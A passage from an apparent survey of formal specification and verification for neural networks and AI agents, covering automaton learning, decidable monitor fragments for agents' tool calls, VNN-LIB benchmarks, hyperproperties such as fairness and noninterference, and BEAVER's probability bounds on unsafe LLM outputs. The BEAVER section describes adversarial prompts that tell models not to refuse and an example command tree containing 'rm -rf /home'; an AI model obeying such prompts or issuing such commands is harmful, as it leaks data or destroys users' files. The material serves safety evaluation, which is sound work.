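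Suppose H allows any number of refunds after the first approval. It has the states *none* (no approval yet), *some* and *refused*. An approval moves H from *none* to *some* and adds a token to the stack. A refund removes the token and leaves H in *some*. The stack is empty before the approval and after the refund, so the pair (*none*, *some*) is in the table. A second refund breaks the rule, but H still accepts the run. The check returns "approve refund refund", and the program tries this run on the network.

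The statistical guarantee also survives, because its proof needs only L(H) ⊆ L(A), whether or not A is regular.

If the network follows the refund rule perfectly, its language is not regular and no hypothesis can match it, but the loop can still end. The first hypothesis accepts exactly the runs without refunds. Later ones count unused approvals up to some number k and treat any higher count as k. They never accept a forbidden run, because their count never exceeds the true one, but they wrongly reject some allowed runs, such as k + 1 approvals followed by k + 1 refunds. Once such runs are too rare to turn up in the sample, the program reports "satisfied".

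With a stack in the specification, the company no longer has to choose between a strict and a loose bounded version of the rule. Every counterexample breaks the actual rule, and L* finds a suitable k by itself. The restriction to finite automata is therefore partly for convenience. One drawback of a pushdown specification is that its shortest counterexample can be exponentially long in the number of states and kinds of token.

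### Where the extension stops

A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that generates runs, and it corresponds to a pushdown automaton that may guess. For example, a context-free grammar can require the second half of a run to repeat the first half in reverse. With no marker in the middle, the automaton has to guess where the first half ends. It accepts if any guess works, so swapping its accepting and non-accepting states no longer gives the complement. Unlike finite automata, pushdown automata can't always be made deterministic.

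For context-free specifications in general, inclusion is undecidable even when H accepts every run. The standard proof encodes a program's execution as a run that lists its successive memory states. A grammar can generate every run that is *not* a correct record of the program halting, because a single mistake makes the record incorrect and the equivalent pushdown automaton can guess where the mistake is. This grammar allows every run exactly when the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. The same proof rules out a general algorithm for checking universality, which is whether the company's specification allows every run and so forbids nothing.

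If the grammar describes the *forbidden* runs, the program needs no complement. It can use the same table of pairs to search for a run that H accepts and the grammar generates. The program can also handle several separate stack-based rules by checking H against one at a time, even though no single stack can check both that refunds never outnumber approvals and that reads never outnumber logins.

The hypothesis has to stay regular too. If H and A each have a stack, their product needs two, and inclusion is undecidable even when both automata are deterministic. Visibly pushdown automata are an exception, since inclusion between two of them over the same actions is decidable. In these automata, the action alone determines whether a token is added to the stack, removed from it, or neither. Approvals and refunds fit this pattern, as do opening and closing tags.

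Researchers have extracted surrogates richer than finite automata. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply L* to a trained network, look for a pattern in the growing sequence of finite automata that L* produces, and turn that pattern into a grammar. Their method covers only a subclass of context-free grammars. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) studies tree automata, which read nested structures instead of flat sequences.

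### Checking with only a membership test

Another way around undecidable inclusion is to skip the check and treat the specification as an oracle, a program that answers yes or no on a single run and whose workings the verifier doesn't inspect. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) takes this approach. The oracle can be a grammar, ordinary code or another neural network.

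In this method, L* learns the set of violations instead of the network's language. The program answers "yes" to a membership query if the network accepts the run and the oracle forbids it. If the resulting automaton accepts anything, the network certainly violates the specification, because L* creates an accepting state only after a "yes". The automaton then describes the errors. If it accepts nothing, the program reports "satisfied". The program limits the number of states because L* might otherwise never stop.

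A verdict of "satisfied" has the same formal guarantee as in PDV, with δ in place of γ and the same formula for the sample size, but it is backed only by random testing with a small sample. Until the program finds a violation, every entry in the table is "no" and the hypothesis accepts nothing, so "satisfied" always comes from the first random sample. PDV can also find violations that no sample contained, such as "approve login logout read" in the earlier example, by comparing its hypothesis with the specification. L* on violations has no comparable way to search for its first violation.

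In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) tested the method on networks from several fields. The average times below varied with ε and δ.

| Training data | Requirement on accepted runs | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses | Parentheses balance | Satisfied | 0.006–1.4 s |
| Two kinds of bracket | Brackets nest correctly | Violated | 24–216 s |
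| Cruise controller | No braking unless the driver has accelerated since last braking | Satisfied | 0.004–0.5 s |
| Online shop with planted faults | No purchase with an empty cart | Violated | 103–191 s |
| Online shop with planted faults | No two purchase clicks in a row | Violated | 148–428 s |
| Server logs | No message types absent from normal training logs | Violated | 456–555 s |
| Human DNA | A and T outnumber C and G in a six-letter region | Satisfied | 5–868 s |

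The first two requirements are not regular. For balanced parentheses, the network had classified all 50,000 held-out sequences correctly, and the program found no violation among about 240,000 random runs at its strictest setting. Mayr and colleagues describe this test as a case of an undecidable problem, since no algorithm can decide whether a regular language is contained in an arbitrary context-free one. But a deterministic pushdown automaton can check balanced parentheses, so PDV could have used this specification too. The same applies to their other context-free test, which required some number of opening parentheses followed by a larger number of closing ones. That test was also easy, because every balanced run violates it.

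For the network for two kinds of bracket, the verdict depends heavily on the sample. At the loosest setting, with ε and δ both 0.005, five runs of the program took 24.5 seconds on average, and the longest took 122.4. The other four must have taken about 0.03 seconds in total, so they evidently stopped at the first sample and reported "satisfied". Only the longest run found that the network violates the requirement. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows the network to violate the requirement in up to 1 of its runs in 200.

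Checking violations directly has an advantage over extracting an automaton first. For the cruise controller, extraction produced several automata that broke the braking rule, but the network rejected every counterexample. A search through 2 million random sequences for each of these automata found no real violation. PDV would also have rejected these false alarms. For the DNA network, every attempt at extraction ran out of time, while the direct check finished. But a network that rejects nearly all random sequences would also pass this check, so passing it is weak evidence about how the network handles the sequences it was trained to recognise.

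The log classifier had labelled no anomalous log as normal in a test set of 33,600 logs, yet the program found a violation within seconds and spent the rest of the time learning the automaton. The English version of another requirement for this network doesn't match the check. In English, every log with at most five messages of types 4 and 21 counts as normal. The check searches for logs that the network classifies as normal and that exceed the limit, so it tests the converse. The reported verdict, "satisfied", is plausible only for the converse, because a log of random messages can easily stay within the limit without being normal.

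### Two counters, registers and logic

A second counter matters once both counters affect the same decision. Suppose a refund uses up an approval or, if none is left, a voucher, while an exchange uses up a voucher. A monitor can easily follow this rule with two counters. But a specification language whose automata can increase and decrease two counters and test whether each is zero can express any computation.

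*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses this to show that no program can always tell whether a specification in such a language ever forbids anything. The proof starts from two-counter machines, which Marvin Minsky showed to be as powerful as any computer. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it isn't, or halts the machine.

Ray turns the machine into a specification with two actions, "tick" and "safe". Each tick carries out one instruction, and the halting instruction becomes the *violated* state. "Safe" leads to a state in which everything is allowed, so the specification always permits some behaviour. A run of ticks breaks the specification exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. For example, the machine could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if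 it finds one. Deciding whether the specification ever forbids a tick would then settle Goldbach's conjecture.

Inclusion is undecidable for the same reason, since an automaton that accepts every run meets the specification exactly when the specification forbids nothing. Enforcement is still easy because a monitor executes only one instruction per tick.

Registers let an automaton handle the data that actions carry. Consider the rule that a refund may go only to the card that made the latest payment. A DFA needs a state for each possible card, which for 16-digit numbers could mean 10 quadrillion states. A register automaton needs three states and one register. It stores the card used for each payment and checks each refund against the stored card. For deterministic register automata that test only whether values are equal, analysis and inclusion are both decidable, because a program can track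 which values match instead of the values themselves. For nondeterministic ones, inclusion is undecidable in general when the data can take infinitely many values.

Two made-up cards are enough to check whether the card rule forbids anything, but not to verify the network, which may treat one particular card number differently from all others. If the set of cards is fixed and finite, the rule is regular and PDV applies as before, but its result covers only those cards.

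First-order logic adds variables, relations, and the words "for all" and "there exists". It can express the order-lookup rule from Kamath and colleagues, that an order exists and belongs to the confirmed customer. A monitor can check this against the database, as long as the variables range over the finite data stored there. If they range over all whole numbers and the formula uses addition and multiplication, even membership can be undecidable. Analysis can fail even without arithmetic, since Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every first-order formula whether anything satisfies it.

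The last three columns of this table state whether a program can always answer the question.

| Specification language | Example | Does one run comply? | Does a finite automaton comply? | Does the specification forbid anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | No read while logged out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic pushdown automaton | Refunds never outnumber approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
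| Context-free grammar of allowed runs | The second half reverses the first | Yes | No | No |
| Two counters with tests for zero | Refunds use approvals, then vouchers | Yes | No | No |
| Deterministic automaton with equality registers | Refund only to the card that paid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-order logic | The order exists and belongs to the customer | Only with limits on the variables | No | No |

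### Rules that a program can still analyse

A "No" in the table applies to a language as a whole, and useful parts of it can still be decidable. Ray identifies one such part for agents' tool calls. It combines three kinds of component, and a run breaks the specification if it breaks any of them:

- finite automata with registers that test whether values are equal;
- monitors that run a separate copy for each key, such as a customer or a recipient, where each action affects only the copy for the key it names;
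- a fixed set of counters that can only go up.

The per-key monitors may also contain counters that only increase. A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the amount in the current action, only with a constant. An algorithm can then decide whether such a specification forbids anything using memory that grows at most polynomially with the specification's size, although the time may grow exponentially.

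Two simplifications make this possible. First, if a rule caps a recipient's payments at 500 dollars, all totals above 500 are equivalent because the total never falls, so the counter needs only 502 values, from 0 to 501. Second, if a run breaks a per-key rule, the actions for one key are enough to break it, so the program has to follow only one key. An unlimited number of customers is then no harder to analyse than one. However, a monitor still has to store something for every key it has seen, so its memory grows with the number of customers.

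The restriction is that counters can't go down, be reset or be compared with each other. Allowing comparison alone would make the problem undecidable again. If one counter records all additions and another all subtractions, their difference acts as a counter that goes up and down, and it is zero exactly when the two are equal. Two such pairs would make a two-counter machine.

Ray shows that the fragment covers authentication before access, spending caps per recipient, quotas and a ban on sending after the user has revoked access. Applying the same conditions to the customer-service agent gives this picture:

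| Policy | In the fragment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No read of a record unless that customer is logged in | Yes | One small monitor per customer |
| At most three refunds | Yes | One counter and a constant |
| At most 500 dollars in refunds per customer per day | Yes, with a trusted clock | Customer and date together form the key |
| Refund only to a card that paid for the order | Yes | Order and card together form the key |
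| No refund larger than the amount paid | No | Compares an amount with a running total |
| Refunds never outnumber approvals | No | Compares two counters |

The work is a preprint under review, and its decidability results are proved by hand. An accompanying script compares the simplified and original rules only in small cases, with caps of at most three and runs of at most five actions. Ray describes the fragment as a middle ground that matches the caps, quotas and rate limits in use, but the paper contains no survey of companies' policies, and the two exclusions in the table are ordinary business rules.

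A rule outside the fragment may still be decidable. The refund rule needs only one stack, so the table of pairs can still analyse it on its own. The company could also bring it into the fragment by requiring each refund to name an approval that no earlier refund has used. Each approval then gets its own monitor with four states: not yet given, available, used and *violated*. This rule is stricter, because an approval for one customer's refund no longer covers a refund to somebody else, but that is probably what the company wanted.

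## How are specifications written when inputs are numbers or images?

The automata and formulas in the earlier sections read sequences of symbols. Most neural network verifiers instead check networks that take fixed-length lists of numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel. Specifications for these networks usually consist of linear constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of inputs and outputs. The standard format is VNN-LIB, which the annual competition VNN-COMP uses.

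### Two specifications written out

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take five numbers: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. They return a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (2017), which presented one of the first verifiers for such networks, used them as its case study. Property 3 is the one that forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is "directly ahead and approaching". The benchmark turns those four words into this precondition:

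- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The angle between the two headings is at least 3.10 radians, so the aircraft fly in almost opposite directions.
- The network's own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The numeric bounds cover far fewer situations than the English description does. For example, they exclude an intruder 2,000 feet ahead. At these speeds, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so the situations the bounds do cover are less than a second from a collision.

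Part of the VNN-LIB version looks like this, with rounded values:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.3035))  ; distance at least 1,500 feet
(assert (<= X_0 -0.2986))  ; distance at most 1,800 feet
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))      ; own speed at least 980 feet per second
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))      ; "clear of conflict" scores no higher than "weak left"
```

The values look odd because the network takes scaled inputs. The last line is part of the negated property, because a VNN-LIB file describes the counterexamples. Three more lines compare "clear of conflict" with the other advisories, and together the four require it to have the lowest score. If no input satisfies every line of the file, the property holds.

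Local robustness has the same structure. Let x̂ be an image that the network correctly puts in class c, and let f_j(x) be the network's score for class j on image x. The requirement is:

for every image x, if |x_i − x̂_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j.

In one competition benchmark, an image has 3,072 values, and each can change by up to ε = 1/255, which is one step of brightness. A lower and an upper bound for each value make 6,144 constraints on the inputs. The file also needs an "or" for the outputs, because an input is a counterexample if any wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Cordeiro and colleagues give a smaller example with 792 inputs, where one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

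Version 1.0 of the format could describe only one network with one input and one output. It also had no trigonometric functions, so a power-grid benchmark had to compute constraint violations inside the network. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to a similar workaround, merging several networks into one file, because the verifier then checks something different from what engineers deploy. In their new version, a specification can include several networks and constrain values inside a network. Whoever writes the specification must also choose a number type, and choosing "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding errors. Every benchmark in the competition's main track is now available in version 2.0.

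### What the competition checks

Ladner and colleagues don't classify the 2026 benchmarks by type of property, but the proposers' descriptions are detailed enough to sort most of them. The main track has 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances (individual problems) in total.

| What the benchmark checks | Benchmarks | Instances | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 11 | 2,227 | 66% |
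| Behaviour specific to an application | 6 | 601 | 18% |
| Artificial problems for testing verifiers | 3 | 192 | 6% |
| A mixture, or unclear | 3 | 203 | 6% |
| No description yet | 1 | 150 | 4% |

Robustness therefore makes up 46 percent of the benchmarks and two thirds of the instances. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of those instances, and without it robustness's share of instances would fall to half. The competition weights all benchmarks equally in its scores, so 46 percent is the better measure of how much robustness matters to a participant.

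The six application benchmarks include ACAS Xu. Another requires that a network's settings for a power grid not violate the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance. A third bounds the prediction errors of networks that look up database records, and a fourth concerns the stability of a drone's controller.

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes the field as centred on robustness, which can be defined precisely even when a fuller specification is impractical. The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, tends to include problems that tools can handle, because benchmarks enter the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for them. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of the instances.

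### A pedestrian is not a constraint on pixels

The rule that a car must brake in the step after a pedestrian appears is a regular safety property with a small automaton over the symbols *pedestrian*, *clear*, *brake* and *drive*. Applying it to camera images requires a labelling function, which maps each image to *pedestrian* or *clear*. No inequality between pixel values does this, because changing a pedestrian's coat or moving them two metres changes thousands of pixels but not the correct label, while replacing them with a poster of a pedestrian changes the correct label but may change very few pixels.

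A proof about the symbols is reliable only if the labelling function is accurate. If it labels an image of a pedestrian at dusk as *clear*, a car that drives on satisfies the specification. If it labels a poster as *pedestrian*, the verifier reports a false violation. The customer-service agent avoids this problem because its labelling function only has to read the name of a tool. For a camera, the labelling function has to solve the perception problem that the network was meant to solve.

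Difficulties remain even when every input has a clear meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a program that passes real objects through an embedding function e, which turns them into lists of numbers. The network f processes the numbers, and a function u turns the result back into something meaningful. Proving a requirement on the whole program takes three steps:

1. The network f has some property of lists of numbers.
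2. Any network with that property, placed between e and u, behaves correctly on real objects.
3. Any component that behaves in this way makes the whole program meet its requirement.

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN proves only the first step. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between what users want to state about objects and what verifiers can check about numbers. As a simple example, if someone scaled the ACAS Xu speed inputs by the wrong factor, the verifier's proof would still be valid, but it would apply to aircraft flying at different speeds from those intended.

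One example is an input that can only be "no" or "yes", encoded as 0 or 1. A specification can require the value to be 0 or 1, but each such "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification, and 20 of these inputs have over a million combinations. Most people therefore allow any value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range also covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not correspond to any real input.

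The gap is wider for text. The safeNLP benchmark includes users' questions about whether they are talking to a machine. Its developers generated rewordings of each sentence, partly with a language model, and converted them into points in a 30-dimensional space. The specification requires the network to give the same answer for every point in the smallest box containing these points. Some points in the box may match no sentence, and rewordings the developers didn't generate may lie outside it. The specification also relies on the generated sentences having kept the original meaning.

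One way to manage the gap is to include e and u in the specification. Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one language that supports this, Vehicle, which two of them helped to develop. A user writes one specification in terms of the problem, and a compiler produces low-level constraints for a verifier and a statement for use in a proof about the whole system. This makes the translation explicit, so people can check it. This approach doesn't supply a labelling function for pedestrians, and researchers have tried three ways to address this.

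### Certifying regions around known images

The most common approach uses the data set as the labelling function. The specification takes the label that people gave each image and extends it to a small region around that image. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the union of these regions as a stand-in for the set of inputs the network will receive in practice, which nobody can define mathematically.

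A 2026 competition benchmark indicates how often a verifier can prove such specifications for image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 percent of the images, the verifier also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would alter the correct answer. With a limit of 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the verifier found proofs for 35.5 percent. About 5 percent of the 60,000 verification attempts across six networks ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

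These proofs cover only images inside the regions. A new photograph will almost always be outside them, because a difference of more than ε in a single value is enough to put it outside a known image's region. One can also run the verifier on each new image as it arrives, but without a label the result shows only that changes of up to ε don't change the network's answer, which may still be wrong.

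Regions based on physical changes are more meaningful but can be tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves. Its example movements are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

### Using a second network as part of the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a trained network act as the labelling function. To specify that a car must slow down at stop signs, they train a second network g to recognise stop signs and require that

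for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This is an ordinary constraint on the outputs of two networks that receive the same image. The verifier encodes both networks and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything other than the required output. Xie and colleagues needed only minor changes to an existing verifier, Marabou.

The experiments tested three kinds of property on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 2,200 verification tasks in all. The first property requires f to output a class whenever g detects it. The second requires f to be confident on inputs that g judges similar to the training data. The third requires two networks to compute nearly the same function. On digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every task except one, which ran out of time. On traffic signs, it refuted the second and third properties every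 time but proved the first for every network, which gave 50 proofs across the 2,200 tasks.

The networks were very small, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and the traffic-sign images measured 16 by 16 pixels. The 50 proofs also need a vacuity check. They cover every possible image, including random noise, and the property would be true for any f if the network g never output "yes".

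Even when g works, a proof shows only that f agrees with it. If both networks fail to recognise a stop sign covered in snow, the property holds for that image even though the car doesn't stop. If each network misses 2 percent of signs independently, both miss the same sign in 0.04 percent of cases, but if they tend to miss the same signs, the figure can be as high as 2 percent. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture, but some images may be hard for both networks anyway.

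The opposite error produces false alarms, because the verifier can find a meaningless pattern that happens to trigger g. Xie and colleagues suggest excluding such images with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The verifier would ignore images that the autoencoder reproduces badly, so the proof would also depend on the autoencoder.

VNN-LIB 2.0 has since made extra networks easier to use in specifications by allowing them directly. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition use one in the opposite direction, to generate images. In one benchmark, the inputs are an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway and two variables for the surroundings. A generator turns these four numbers into an image, which is then fed to the controller under test. The precondition is again a set of simple bounds on meaningful quantities, so it doesn't have to define a taxiway in pixels. However,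 the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

### Using the network's own activation patterns

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for the specification inside the network. In many networks, each hidden neuron either outputs zero (inactive) or a positive number (active). For each class, they record which neurons are almost always active and which are almost always inactive on training images of that class. Neurons that vary are left out. If neurons 1 and 3 are nearly always active for images of a seven and neuron 4 is nearly always inactive, the specification for this class is:

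for every image x, if neurons 1 and 3 are active and neuron 4 is inactive, the network outputs "seven".

Geng and colleagues also check that no image can fit the patterns of two classes. Unlike a region around one photograph, a pattern can include images that look quite different from each other. On handwritten digits, they verified patterns that covered 84 percent of the data. On CIFAR-10, adding a pattern to the precondition let them verify regions ten times as large.

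Activation patterns that constrain many neurons exclude many images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) therefore searches for the smallest set of neurons that still allows a proof. It found that a small fraction of the neurons in the original patterns was often enough, and the verifiable regions grew by orders of magnitude. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such specifications because it can constrain hidden neurons, although none of the 23 main-track benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses an activation pattern.

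This approach takes its labels from the network it is checking. If the network treats a badly written 1 as a 7, the image may well fit the pattern for 7, and the specification then requires the wrong answer. The proof establishes that the network is consistent with its own internal categories. Checking whether those categories match the real ones takes labelled test data, and the result is again a statistic. A more modest use would be to flag inputs that fit no pattern and pass them to a person.

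### Numbers that change over time

Controllers read new measurements at every step, so a single check of inputs against outputs may not be enough. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) study a recurrent network that acts in an environment and receives new readings as a result. They choose a number of steps and replace the recurrent network with an equivalent one without recurrence, in effect one copy per step. A verifier can then check properties written in a restricted version of linear temporal logic. The method is sound and complete up to the chosen number of steps, but a 20-step check does not cover a violation at step 21, and each additional step makes the network larger.

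*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks Using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids the copies by searching for an invariant, a statement about the network's memory that stays true from one step to the next. Suppose a memory value starts at 0, and each step halves it and adds an input between −1 and 1. The value always stays between −2 and 2, because halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2, and this one calculation covers every step. In the paper's tests, this approach was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. It can fail to prove a true property if the program finds no suitable invariant.

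A person can also supply the invariant, as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, do for a car in a crosswind. The car must stay within 3 units of the centre of the road. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step, a neural network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement on the network is:

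if x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the output differs from y − 2x by less than 1.25.

With perfect readings, an output of exactly y − 2x and a steady wind, the car would be back at the centre after the next step. Errors and changes in the wind can move it away from there. An error in the current reading counts twice, so it adds up to 0.5, and an error in the previous reading adds up to 0.25. The network's output may be off by almost 1.25, and the wind may change by up to 1. The total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is then within 3.25, and the same argument applies to the following step.

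Marabou checked the requirement for a network of over 20,000 nodes, and the proof assistant Agda checked the argument about the car. Together, the two checks cover runs of any length. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the network is far larger than the task needs. Their model also puts no limit on the car's sideways velocity, so the car in the proof can correct its course arbitrarily sharply.

Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition have a similar aim. One checks that a drone controller is stable. The other checks functions that certify a controller as safe, including whether a system that starts in a safe set of states always stays there. Together they make up 92 of the 3,373 instances.

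## Which requirements cannot be stated about a single run?

A specification in any of the languages described so far, from regular expressions to first-order logic, divides runs into allowed and forbidden ones, and a system complies if it produces only allowed runs. A more expressive language can define more such divisions, but none of them can capture a requirement under which the same run is acceptable in one system or situation and unacceptable in another.

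### Two customers

Ana and Ben each ask for a refund on the same model of faulty kettle. Their records differ only in postcode, and the company requires that postcodes make no difference to the decision. An agent that refunds Ana and refuses Ben breaks this rule, although neither decision is wrong by itself, since the company would accept an agent that refunds both or one that refuses both.

No set of allowed runs can express the rule that Ana and Ben must get the same decision. An agent that refunds both complies, so the set has to include a refund for Ana. An agent that refuses both also complies, so the set has to include a refusal for Ben. An agent that refunds Ana and refuses Ben then passes, because each of its runs is in the set, even though it breaks the rule.

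Clarkson and Schneider solve this in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. Each set in a hyperproperty is the complete behaviour of a system that complies. For the two customers, the hyperproperty contains {refund Ana, refund Ben} and {refuse Ana, refuse Ben} but not the two mixed behaviours.

Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, uses this distinction to classify specifications for neural networks. Local robustness is an ordinary property because it concerns only the neighbours of one fixed input. Global robustness is a hyperproperty because it requires similar outputs for every pair of similar inputs. Global robustness makes more sense for scores than for accept/reject verdicts. If inputs vary continuously, a network that accepts some and rejects others has a boundary between the two groups,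 and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close.

Seshia also lists three broad kinds of fairness. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, so one pair of similar customers who are treated differently is enough to show a violation. Counterfactual fairness compares how Ben is treated with how he would be treated if he lived elsewhere, and somebody has to decide what else about him would be different. Group fairness compares whole populations, for example by requiring that the chance of a refund not depend on the postcode.

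Secrecy also requires comparing runs. A rule about single runs can forbid the agent from showing Ben's card number to Ana. But if the agent tells Ana "please try again later" exactly when Ben has an open complaint, she can learn something about Ben from a reply that is harmless in any one conversation. To rule this out, the company has to require that Ana see the same replies across runs in which she does the same things and Ben's record differs. Security researchers call this requirement noninterference.

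### Checking two copies side by side

If two runs are enough to show a violation, a verifier can use self-composition, which treats two copies of the system as one larger system. Each run of the larger system is a pair of runs of the original, so "if two customers differ only in their postcodes, they get the same decision" becomes an ordinary property of a single run.

For finite automata, comparing two runs takes little computation. Suppose a network reads a customer's history and grants or refuses a refund, and L* has learned a hypothesis automaton H with 26 states, the average in the main test of property-directed verification. Two copies of H have 676 pairs of states. A program can search these for two histories that differ only in the postcode and lead to different decisions, then try both on the network. As in the original loop, the result either confirms a violation or gives L* a history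 it can use to correct H.

The published method doesn't include this check, but a weaker form of its statistical guarantee would still hold. If H gives the same output for two histories and the network doesn't, then H and the network must differ on at least one of them. So if they differ on less than a fraction ε of random histories, less than a fraction 2ε of random pairs can be violations. This assumes that each history in a pair, taken alone, follows the distribution the program sampled from.

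Verifiers that work on the network itself need more computation. Two copies have twice as many neurons, and the worst-case time of exact methods grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so doubling the network can square that time. The search is also wider than for local robustness, which considers only a small region, because here the first input can be anything. The requirement is still easy to write in VNN-LIB 2.0, where one specification can refer to several networks.

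Self-composition uses a fixed number of copies of the system, and for some hyperproperties no fixed number is enough. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the average response time over all runs. A few slow responses don't prove that a system exceeds the limit, because many fast ones may bring the average down. Group fairness has the same difficulty.

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so Ana and Ben may get different answers by chance, and so may Ana if she asks twice. A fair comparison of the two customers therefore has to compare the probabilities of their answers.

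### One response in a thousand

The requirement that fewer than one response in a thousand contain a leak can't be stated about a single run, because it limits how often leaks occur. Two models can produce exactly the same set of responses even if one leaks in one response in a million and the other in half of them. Their sets of runs are identical, so even a hyperproperty can't distinguish them unless the runs themselves record probabilities. The specification needs a property of one response, "contains no leak", and a limit on the probability of violating it.

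Sampling can support such a claim statistically. If 2,995 random responses to a prompt contain no leak, the leak rate is below one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, because a model with a higher rate would produce 2,995 responses without a leak less than 5 percent of the time.

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds for a single prompt that don't depend on random sampling. Its program reads the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. There are too many responses to add up all their probabilities, so the program explores the most probable ones and keeps track of the remaining probability.

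BEAVER stores them in a tree whose root is the empty response and whose branches are tokens. The leaves form the frontier. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If that leaf's response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once and adds a new leaf for each possible next token. If the response is finished, BEAVER checks whether it complies. The lower bound on compliance is the total probability of the finished responses that have passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

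Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers a request to list files by writing a command. A response violates the property if it contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the name of the password file. The program stops when every unresolved leaf has a probability of at most 0.08:

```
start 1.00
├─ ls 0.60
│  ├─ -la 0.36
│  │  ├─ (stop) 0.30         complies
│  │  └─ . 0.06              unresolved
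│  ├─ (stop) 0.18            complies
│  └─ -R 0.06                unresolved
├─ echo 0.15
│  ├─ ~ 0.10
│  │  └─ (stop) 0.10         complies
│  └─ (stop) 0.05            unresolved
├─ rm 0.12
│  ├─ -rf 0.10
│  │  ├─ /home 0.09
│  │  │  └─ (stop) 0.09      violates
│  │  └─ (stop) 0.01         unresolved
│  └─ (stop) 0.02            unresolved
├─ chmod 0.05                unresolved
├─ cat 0.05                  unresolved
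└─ (stop) 0.03               unresolved
```

The probabilities of the compliant responses add up to 0.58, and the violation has probability 0.09, so the probability of compliance lies between 0.58 and 0.91. Finding these bounds took eight runs of the model. Four of the unresolved leaves are finished responses, and checking them would narrow the interval to between 0.66 and 0.88 without running the model again.

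To leave no partial response with a probability above a tolerance ε, any program of this kind must expand every partial response more probable than ε. Suresh and colleagues prove that BEAVER expands only those, so no other order of exploration can reach this goal with fewer expansions.

### What BEAVER found

The current version covers three tasks and five open-weight models, with 300 prompts per task. In the privacy task, the model has to complete a list of names and email addresses from the energy company Enron, whose internal emails became public. In the other two, it has to continue a program or a sentence. All the prompts push the model towards a violation, for example with instructions not to refuse. BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if the upper bound on compliance is below 90 percent, meaning that more than 10 percent of responses are violations.

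| Prompts certified risky, out of 300 | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 103 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 | 117 | 281 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 | 120 | 262 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 | 97 | 93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 | 155 | 279 |

The comparison method samples responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives bounds that are certain to hold. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as this method did on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on secure code. On privacy the counts were almost equal, because a few short addresses account for most of the probability and sampling soon finds them. However, sampling kept finding the same addresses and needed 13 times as many runs of the model as BEAVER.

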